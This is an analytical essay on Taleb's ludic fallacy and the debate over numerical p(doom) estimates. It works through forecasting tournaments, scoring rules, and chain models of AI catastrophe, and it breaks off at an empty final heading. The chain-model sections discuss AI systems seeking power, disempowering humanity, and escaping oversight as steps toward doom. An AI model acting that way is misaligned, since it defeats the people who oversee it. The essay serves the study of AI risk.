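# Taleb's ludic fallacy and the criticism of numerical p(doom) estimates

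## What Taleb means by the ludic fallacy

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published figures vary widely. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gives less than 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more than 95%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Some of the spread, but not most of it, comes from differing questions; the survey covered a hundred years and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count, so each figure is a subjective probability, which expresses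 how confident a person is in a claim and does not require frequency data. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the number, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks with some sarcasm why one should not just make a number up.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering, coined the phrase "ludic fallacy" for a talk on risk and published it in 2007. *Ludus* is Latin for game. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb describes the fallacy as supposing that the uncertainty of real life resembles that of games and exams. In a casino, the player knows the rules and can calculate the odds. No table pays a million times the stake, and the roulette wheel never starts landing on one number 95% of the time. Outside the casino, people have to discover the odds, and often cannot even list the sources of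 uncertainty. Critics of p(doom) seldom use Taleb's phrase, but they make much the same objection, that forecasters quote odds, as a roulette player might, for an event whose rules nobody knows.

### The coin

Taleb explains the idea with two invented characters. Dr. John is an engineer who works as an actuary. Fat Tony began as a bank clerk and got rich by buying property from banks that did not care about the price. Taleb asks them to assume that a coin is fair, tells them it has come up heads 99 times in a row, and asks for the odds of tails on the next throw. Dr. John answers one half, since the throws are independent. Fat Tony answers no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded.

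The numbers favour Tony by an absurd margin. A fair coin gives 99 heads in a row with probability (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 × 10^-30. Suppose that before the first throw Tony had thought it a million to one against the coin having two heads. A two-headed coin gives 99 heads with certainty. Bayes' rule, which fixes how far evidence should move a belief, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

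(1/1,000,000) × 1 / (1.6 × 10^-30) ≈ 6 × 10^23

The odds are now about 6 × 10^23 to 1 that the coin is a trick one. Twenty heads would have been enough to raise Tony's one-in-a-million suspicion to about even odds, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. His figure of 1% can also be derived. If every degree of loading was equally likely beforehand, then after 99 heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 101 chance of tails on the next throw.

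Dr. John's arithmetic is correct. The question told him to assume a fair coin, and on that assumption the answer is one half after any run of heads. Taleb grants that Dr. John would beat Tony in any exam. But Dr. John treats the coin's fairness as a fact, while Tony treats it as a stranger's claim, and anyone betting on the next throw should side with Tony. Tony's answer is still good Bayesian reasoning, because he weighs two hypotheses against the evidence and arrives at a number. Dr. John's mistake is to give the stated rules a probability of one, and nothing in the story counts against using probability itself.

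Tony doubts the assumptions behind a calculated probability, while Dr. John does not. The general name for this doubt is model uncertainty. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Black Swan*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2018, illustrates it with an investor whose model puts the probability of some market disaster at 0.01%. The investor allows for that risk but forgets that the model may be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the disaster has a 10% chance of happening if it is. The total probability is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the model's estimate. Nearly all of that total comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

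It is hard to know where to get figures like the 1% and the 10%. With a coin, anyone can name the rival hypothesis and work out what it predicts, but the business in Taleb's other story could not have named the rival hypotheses it faced.

### The casino

A think tank sponsored by the US Defense Department invited Taleb to a symposium on risk in a Las Vegas casino. He planned to tell the audience that a casino was the wrong place to discuss risk because its uncertainty is so tame. He was right about the gambling. The house takes so many bets that any one player's luck barely affects the total. Only a few very rich gamblers can move the result by millions, and the management watched both them and the cheats through an elaborate surveillance system.

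Then he learned what had actually hurt the place. The four largest losses that the casino had suffered or narrowly escaped, Taleb reports, all fell outside its models:

- A tiger maimed the irreplaceable star of the main show, at a cost of around $100 million. The casino had considered the case of the animal leaping into the crowd. Nobody had thought of insuring against an attack on the man who had reared it.
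- A contractor, hurt while building an annex and insulted by the settlement offer, tried to dynamite the pillars in the basement.
- An employee who should have posted tax forms on gamblers' winnings hid them in boxes under his desk for years. The casino nearly lost its licence and paid a very large fine.
- Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and the owner broke the gambling laws by taking the ransom from the casino's funds.

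Taleb estimates that these off-model losses and near-losses exceeded the modelled risks by close to 1,000 to 1. The ratio deserves little weight, because Taleb calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not show it, it includes disasters that did not happen, and the size of the fine is undisclosed. An archived draft of the chapter, *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, refers to the six largest losses but lists the same four. The modelled losses may also have been small because the casino had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit them.

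The story's point doesn't depend on the ratio. The casino had left all four risks out of its calculations, so better arithmetic would not have helped. A cautious manager could have set money aside for "something we have not thought of", which is roughly what Tony does with the coin. But Tony could judge from the 99 heads how seriously to take his suspicion, and the manager would have had no comparable evidence.

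### Unknown rules and large extremes

Taleb uses the term for two different claims. The book's *Glossary* defines the ludic fallacy as basing the study of chance on games and dice, when real life adds a layer of uncertainty about the rules. The same entry then describes the bell curve as an application of the fallacy, which is a claim about the size of extremes. Neither claim implies the other, since large extremes could occur even if everybody knew the rules, and unknown rules need not produce them.

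The claim about extremes depends on a contrast between two kinds of quantity. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) writes that adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of a thousand people barely changes the total weight, while adding Bill Gates increases the total wealth more than 100,000-fold. Taleb calls the domain of quantities like weight Mediocristan and that of quantities like wealth Extremistan. A bell curve fits quantities in Mediocristan but is badly misleading in Extremistan, where a single case can be larger than all the others combined.

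A natural shortcut for estimating the expected loss from a disaster is to multiply a threshold K by the probability p that the loss exceeds K. The correct figure is the integral of the loss, weighted by its probability, over everything above K. Taleb (2019) compares the two in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. Under a bell curve the shortcut is fairly accurate. At a threshold that one case in a hundred exceeds, the correct figure is about 14% higher, and the gap shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. Under a Pareto distribution, the usual model for wealth, the correct figure is α/(α − 1) times the shortcut, where α measures how quickly larger values become rarer. If 20% of people own 80% of the land, α is about 1.16, so the correct figure is more than seven times the shortcut, and raising the threshold does not reduce that ratio. Taleb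 now uses "ludic fallacy" in this paper as the name for the shortcut itself, arguing that a game leaves out the size of the loss.

Taleb is therefore impatient with yes-or-no questions. A trader can think the market is more likely to rise than fall and still bet on a fall, because a fall would be huge. In *Real Life Is Not a Casino*, Taleb writes that "What is the probability of war?" is a meaningless question for risk assessment, since wars vary in size and each size has its own probability.

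Taleb's own work shows that the shortcut and the correct figure agree exactly when the loss is the same everywhere above the threshold. Extinction meets this condition because no death toll can exceed the whole population. Taleb treats the number of victims of a catastrophe as unbounded because the upper limit is usually too remote to matter, but extinction is that limit. His claim about extremes therefore has no direct bearing on whether AI will kill all humans by a given date. Taleb has conceded as much for yes-or-no questions in general. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which he wrote with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, describes bets on such questions as largely immune to Black Swan effects and model errors.

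This concession gives defenders of p(doom) only limited support. It means that the error in a probability is bounded, since a probability lies between zero and one, and that the average score over a long series of yes-or-no forecasts soon stabilizes. Any single forecast can still be badly wrong. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates are too far apart for both to be nearly right, and extinction provides no series of outcomes over which to average their scores.

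The concession also covers only clearly defined events. Many people count outcomes other than extinction as doom, and for them the complaint about extremes still fully applies. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Probability Conflation* that a "war" can mean 200 casualties or a million, so the word doesn't specify a definite event. "Catastrophe" and "disempowerment" are no more exact.

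Taleb's claim about unknown rules, on the other hand, applies directly to extinction, and is the part of his argument that critics of p(doom) can use. *The Fourth Quadrant* estimates that it takes roughly 3,000 days of data to check the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days for one that happens once in 5,000. The rarer the event, the more an estimate of its frequency rests on theory. Human extinction has never happened and would leave no one to record it, so an estimate of its probability rests on theory alone.

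### Knight's distinction

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The second is now called Knightian uncertainty. Slate Star Codex explains the ludic fallacy as treating Knightian uncertainty as risk, which seems a natural way to read Taleb.

Taleb calls Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty artificial, because computable risks hardly exist outside casinos and laboratories. On this view, a critic cannot accept ordinary forecasts as "risk" and single out p(doom) as "uncertainty". Nearly every forecast about the real world has the same problem, and p(doom) is a bad case of it. That is a stronger position than most critics of AI forecasting want, and Taleb does not quite keep to it himself. A year later, in *The Fourth Quadrant*, he allows that statistics works well throughout Mediocristan, and his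 example is the life expectancy that insurers read from their tables, which comes from outside the casino and the laboratory. The boundary between calculable and incalculable odds therefore seems real, even if it is blurred and fewer odds are calculable than economists suppose.

Taleb also accepts that people can put numbers on beliefs. He credits the mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the insight that an opinion amounts to the price at which a person would as readily buy a bet as sell it. By that definition, even an event whose odds cannot be calculated can have a subjective probability. Taleb once held that people should express everything as a degree of belief. He explains in *Real Life Is Not a Casino* that he gave up this view because decisions depend on probability and payoff together, and seldom on probability alone. The same idea underlies his later precautionary principle. His objection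 is to relying on the probability alone, so a person can accept it and still have a p(doom).

### Calibration

The usual test of whether such numbers are any good is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a forecaster calls 30% likely, about 30% should come true. People can train to become better calibrated, but Alexander admits he doesn't know whether this training solves the ludic fallacy or is an example of it.

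Calling calibration a "solution" has some merit, because measuring it means comparing forecasts with what happened, without assuming that the forecaster's model is right. A forecaster who trusts a bad model will see events happen that were nearly impossible under the model, and will score worse for it, as Dr. John would if he had to bet. Taleb once found this sort of evidence persuasive. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, recall that *The Black Swan* praised Tetlock's early tournaments for showing how poorly calibrated political experts were, and they ask why later tournaments, scored in the same way, cannot show that some people are well calibrated.

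But a forecasting tournament is also a game, in which somebody chooses the questions, words them so that they have clear answers, and sets a date for settling them. Taleb considers calibration a highly flawed test except where the payoff is purely yes-or-no. Extinction meets that condition but not the more basic requirement of many resolved cases. A forecaster's record is therefore relevant to p(doom) only if skill on ordinary questions carries over to extraordinary ones. The tournaments that made Tetlock's best forecasters famous used questions that could be settled soon, about events with likelihoods between about 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They wrote in 2022 that neither they nor their critics knew how rare events must be before that happens.

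## Whether AI doom can be given odds

The most detailed case against p(doom) comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic that a probability is right only by counting similar past cases, deducing the figure from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good forecasts. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, nobody has a tested theory of how it would, and no forecaster has a record of predicting anything similar. They conclude that a p(doom) is a guess, and that governments should not restrict AI development because of one.

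Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons, and that a bare number is not a reason. They accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability, and they do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and philosophy, goes further and holds that a p(doom) cannot be wrong about the world and so gives no information about it. Neither essay uses the phrase "ludic fallacy". Narayanan and Kapoor write about reference classes, and the Cosmos essay adds Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

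### Past cases and theories

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the event in question. An insurer estimating the odds that a driver will crash can look at accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by age or type of car. No rule determines which set to use, but in car insurance the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

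Tetlock has defended using reference classes even for events that look unique. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI extinction is far more unusual than anything in geopolitics. They say the difference is one of degree, but not how unusual an event must be before the method stops working.

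The Cosmos essay draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, including the subjective one. Someone reporting a personal degree of belief must still decide whether AI extinction is a case of technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or a transition to a new kind of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number. But if Hájek is right, the problem also affects ceasefire forecasts, which the essay accepts because a good forecaster makes hundreds of similar forecasts and people can check how they turned out. The essay's argument therefore depends mainly on the lack of a track record, and less on the lack of a reference class than it first appears.

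A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization hit the Earth, yet scientists can estimate how often one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency lets them extrapolate to larger ones. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have tried something similar for human-level AI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than the ones about asteroids. It also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

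The Cosmos essay objects mainly that nothing could show a p(doom) to be mistaken. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could repeat the calculation. By contrast, a p(doom) of 30%, or any other figure between 0 and 100%, is compatible with both survival and extinction. Survival would still be evidence, however. If LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% both referred to extinction by 2100, humanity's survival to that date would favour LeCun's figure by 0.9999/0.05, or about 20 to 1. It would favour an estimate of 10% over one of 30% by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Survival could therefore discredit the most extreme pessimists, but it would provide little evidence about the moderate figures that many people give, and it would come too late to guide anyone.

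### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to put numbers on these risks was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock helped organize it. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

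The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, or experts on AI and other threats. According to Hadshar's account, written with the institute, they made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, giving written reasons. People whose reasons improved others' forecasts won prizes. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to settle the long-range questions, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other participants' forecasts.

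The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. But superforecasters did better at this because they predicted other superforecasters' answers well, which may only mean that they knew each other's views.

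Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, even though they were offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result would embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits that explanation.

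Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* raised other problems. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A more troubling problem is that, in a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test this. An estimate that depends so heavily on the question's format hardly measures anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor's description of subjective probabilities as feelings dressed up as numbers seems fair, at least for the public.

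Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, because those forecasts can build up a track record. The tournament asked about several, and the record so far is poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

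Across all 38 resolved questions, including some on climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the trend. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2024 that anyone who trusted these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. The later results remove much of the reason for that preference, but they don't give a reason to prefer the experts' estimates of extinction either.

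Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field a forecasting anomaly, where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formally validating the result could take several years.

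Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its danger, and a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how far the two are linked. Superforecasters who took part put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and still six times with it. This suggests that most of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, which none of the resolved questions tested.

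AI systems now make such forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median probability of 12.3% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while a panel of human experts had given 5% on a similar question. A model had matched superforecasters on the institute's ordinary benchmark in July, but it is as unclear for models as for people whether that skill extends to forecasting catastrophes.

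### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a long record could not expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, forecasting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G gives 1% when the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, each would have to make on the order of a trillion.

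Their footnote derives these figures from the size of G's floor, ε. The required number grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, and with ε = 0.01 these come to 10^8 and 10^12. But the footnote leaves out the constants, and including them makes the task look harder still. F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Each forecaster's score has a variance of 1/4, so the difference between two independent scores has a variance of 1/2. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the advantage must be 1.645 times the standard error:

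N ≈ 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2.2 billion

The same method gives about 2 trillion for the Brier score.

These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Each has good and bad luck on everyday events, and that luck hides the small difference in how they treat rare ones. If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts 99% of the time, and their luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the difference drops from 0.5 to about 0.000025:

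N ≈ 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 110,000

If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions are enough. These two figures rely on a rough normal approximation, and allowing for the lopsided distribution of scores raises them by about a third. Both are still far below the 2.2 billion needed when F and G answer different questions.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, one forecaster puts AI extinction at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. This contrast is even easier to test on other events. If the first forecaster correctly rates 300 independent events at 1% each, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If each event's chance is really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, which would be evidence that the forecaster's ratings were too high. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected, though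 Narayanan and Kapoor call it "empirically undetectable".

Their conclusion about AI may still be right. Testing forecasters' skill at judging rare events would require several hundred such events that are largely independent and resolve within a few years, and that skill would then have to carry over to AI extinction. The problem is again that extinction is so unlike anything else, which no scoring rule can change.

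Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to err on the high side, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. But a forecaster who is equally torn between 1% and one in a million does best on average by reporting the mean, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may better capture what such a person believes. The mean is still the correct figure for someone deciding whether to take a bet, though, and reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

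### Bets and beliefs

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, independently developed de Finetti's idea that betting prices measure belief in the 1920s. Suppose a woman will sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A customer can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. She can rule out guaranteed losses only if her prices obey the laws of probability, which here means they must add up to $1. The argument doesn't require frequencies, so it works for events that have never happened before.

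The betting argument for giving a single probability requires a person to trade at that price. If she could instead offer to buy a ticket that pays $1 in the event of AI extinction for 5 cents and sell it for 40, nobody could exploit her. Someone who finds AI extinction too obscure for a single number can therefore give a range without being irrational. Bets on extinction also have a practical problem, because a pessimist who won could not collect, but the optimist can solve this by paying first. Someone who puts extinction by 2050 at 10% and receives $100 today should, interest aside, be willing to repay up to $111 in 2050 if humanity survives, since 0.9 × $111 is about $100. Over such a long period, though, interest and the risk of default would affect the agreed repayment more than most people's p(doom) would.

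The argument's main limitation is that it guarantees only consistency. LeCun and Yudkowsky can set different prices for a bet on AI doom and each be consistent. The Cosmos essay emphasizes this, and it is right that consistency alone gives an outsider no reason to believe either man.

Alexander's 2024 essay *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers the complaint that such numbers are made up. He argues that a probability does not have to show how much the person giving it knows. Someone can give 50% for heads on a fair coin, and also on a coin they know is biased without knowing which way. He also points out that some forecasters consistently do better than others on one-off questions, which would be impossible if probabilities for such questions were meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about the principle but object to the quality of the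 AI estimates.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers defend forecasting against Taleb on similar lines. They call the choice between improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk a false dichotomy. But they admit that the benefits of forecasting shrink for rare events, so their argument supports forecasting tournaments better than it supports any particular p(doom).

Numbers also reveal disagreements that words hide, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figures are about a thousand times lower, and they cite the episode as evidence that people interpret the numbers very differently. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how likely she thought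 catastrophe was.

### Worldviews that do not converge

According to an argument published in February 2026, people's p(doom) estimates will not move closer together as they share evidence, even if they use Bayesian reasoning, which is supposed to have that effect. Suppose doom is 90% likely on one view of how AI works and 1% likely on a rival view. A pessimist who gives the first view a 90% chance of being right has a p(doom) of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 81%. An optimist who gives it a 10% chance has a p(doom) of about 10%. If both views predicted the history of AI so far equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, and neither estimate moves, however much evidence there is. Evidence a thousand times more likely on the first view would bring both people to about 90%. Without such evidence, each person's p(doom) mainly reflects the view they started with.

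Some evidence could even increase the disagreement between pessimists and optimists. When a new model finds many security flaws in software, a pessimist may see a dangerous capability, while an optimist may see a way to get the flaws repaired.

One critic of the argument imagined a planet that no large meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of a moon coming straight at them. The critic argued that they could surely predict their extinction without a precedent. The reply was that the inhabitants would agree on the physics and so interpret their observations with the same model, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about which model to use. This seems a good reply, though a limited one. The example shows that an unprecedented event can have well-founded odds, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for asteroids, but it doesn't show that AI extinction has them. The critic also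 maintained that an ideal reasoner could settle the question using what people already know about algorithms, economics and politics. That may be true, but people are not ideal reasoners, so it doesn't help them much.

The weak point is the assumption that the rival views fit the evidence equally well, on which the tournament's results are mixed. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes of those questions could do little to show which group was right. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Some of them put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the others put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go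 beyond AI.

Experts and superforecasters show signs of converging on less extreme questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so the gap between them roughly halved. The panel's experts connect AI's importance with its danger, though the two are distinct. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 as 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

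A remedy in the February argument is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates. If they agree only on the event, both sides could watch it happen and take it as confirmation of their own view.

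## Models that multiply a few steps together

Two people who state a single p(doom) each can see that they disagree, but not where. A chain model breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps A, B and C the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, so any mistake must come from the choice of steps or the probabilities assigned to them.

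### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known early model public in April 2021. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he gives these probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation, at a feasible cost: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
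3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Faster AI progress alone cannot explain the change, because the total would be only 9.9% even if the first two steps were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps.

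Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and says his steps are too loosely worded for a prediction market. He also warns that people may find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier steps had happened.

### Four safeguards

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, approach the question from the other side in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They ask what could save humanity and name four safeguards:

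- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Ban:** humanity forbids the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = P(no plateau) × P(no ban, given no plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

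If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the total probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The total rises to 66% if each chance of failure is 90% and falls to 0.01% if each is 10%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that uncertainty about the safeguards produces a wide range of totals, but maintain that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. Whether they are right depends on what counts as significant, since the total is below 1% if each safeguard has a 69% chance of working.

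Their case for higher figures rests on arguments against each safeguard. Oversight, for example, would have to work for the few thousand years they consider. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. They also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. Carlsmith's 5% is for disempowerment by 2070, so its closeness to 6.25% is a coincidence.

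### Splitting and adding safeguards

In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the four-safeguard model, Grossi (2025) shows how easily the 6.25% changes. He starts with someone who knows nothing about the safeguards and so gives each a 50% chance. This follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when a person has no reason to think one more likely than another.

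Grossi then divides oversight into two kinds. One uses AI to watch other AI, and works only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. The other does without such help. If the two are equally likely, each accounts for half of oversight's 50%. But the model reaches oversight only after alignment has failed, which rules out the first kind. The chance that oversight works falls to 25%, and the chance that it fails rises to 75%:

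0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this "roughly a 33% increase", but 9.375 is 50% more than 6.25; the added risk is a third of the new total. He also tries a three-way split, in which some oversight depends on a ban, and gets 10.4%.

Grossi's 25% is also open to question. If the failure of alignment rules out AI-based oversight but provides no other evidence, the odds between the other kind of oversight and no oversight stay at 25 to 50. Oversight then fails two times in three, and the total is 8.3%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could also reply that their 50% already assumed alignment had failed, in which case nothing needs correcting. Someone who professes complete ignorance can therefore arrive at 6.25%, 8.3%, 9.4% or 10.4%, depending only on how they divide up the possibilities.

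Leaving out a safeguard, by contrast, makes the total too high. If humanity has one unlisted safeguard with a 50% chance of working, the total halves to 3.125%. If there are four, each with a 50% chance, it drops to 0.39%. Grossi points out that nobody can estimate the chance that an unknown safeguard works, or how its failure would affect the others.

The drop to 0.39% comes partly from the method. A person who gives "something else saves us" a 50% chance should not raise that to 94% just because they learn that it covers four possibilities. Grossi also goes too far when he concludes that p(doom) probably cannot be given even a range. Unlisted safeguards can only lower an estimate that omits them, so 6.25% is an upper limit if the four original figures are right.

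Dung builds a method on this in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a published reply to the four-safeguard model. His example of a neglected safeguard is a world with many superhuman AI systems, all unaligned, in which each stops the others from taking over. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify this as a special case of oversight. Dung answers that the label makes no difference if nobody considered the scenario when choosing the probability. A list of ways to survive therefore tends to overstate the risk, while a list of ways to be destroyed, such as Carlsmith's, tends to understate it. He proposes using the two resulting estimates as upper and lower bounds. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

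This is a sensible check, but the bounds are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them. Grossi's split raises the total above the supposed upper bound without adding a new route to doom. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% can't be used to refute the 6.25%, because the two models define catastrophe differently and the 50% figures were only illustrative.

Safeguards can also undermine each other. Grossi imagines an accident that frightens governments into cutting off funding for AI research, after which a powerful AI emerges anyway, largely by improving itself. People would then understand it less well than if the research had continued, so the funding cutoff would have made oversight harder. The formula allows for such links, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, but whoever estimates the probabilities has to think of them.

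### The multiple-stage fallacy

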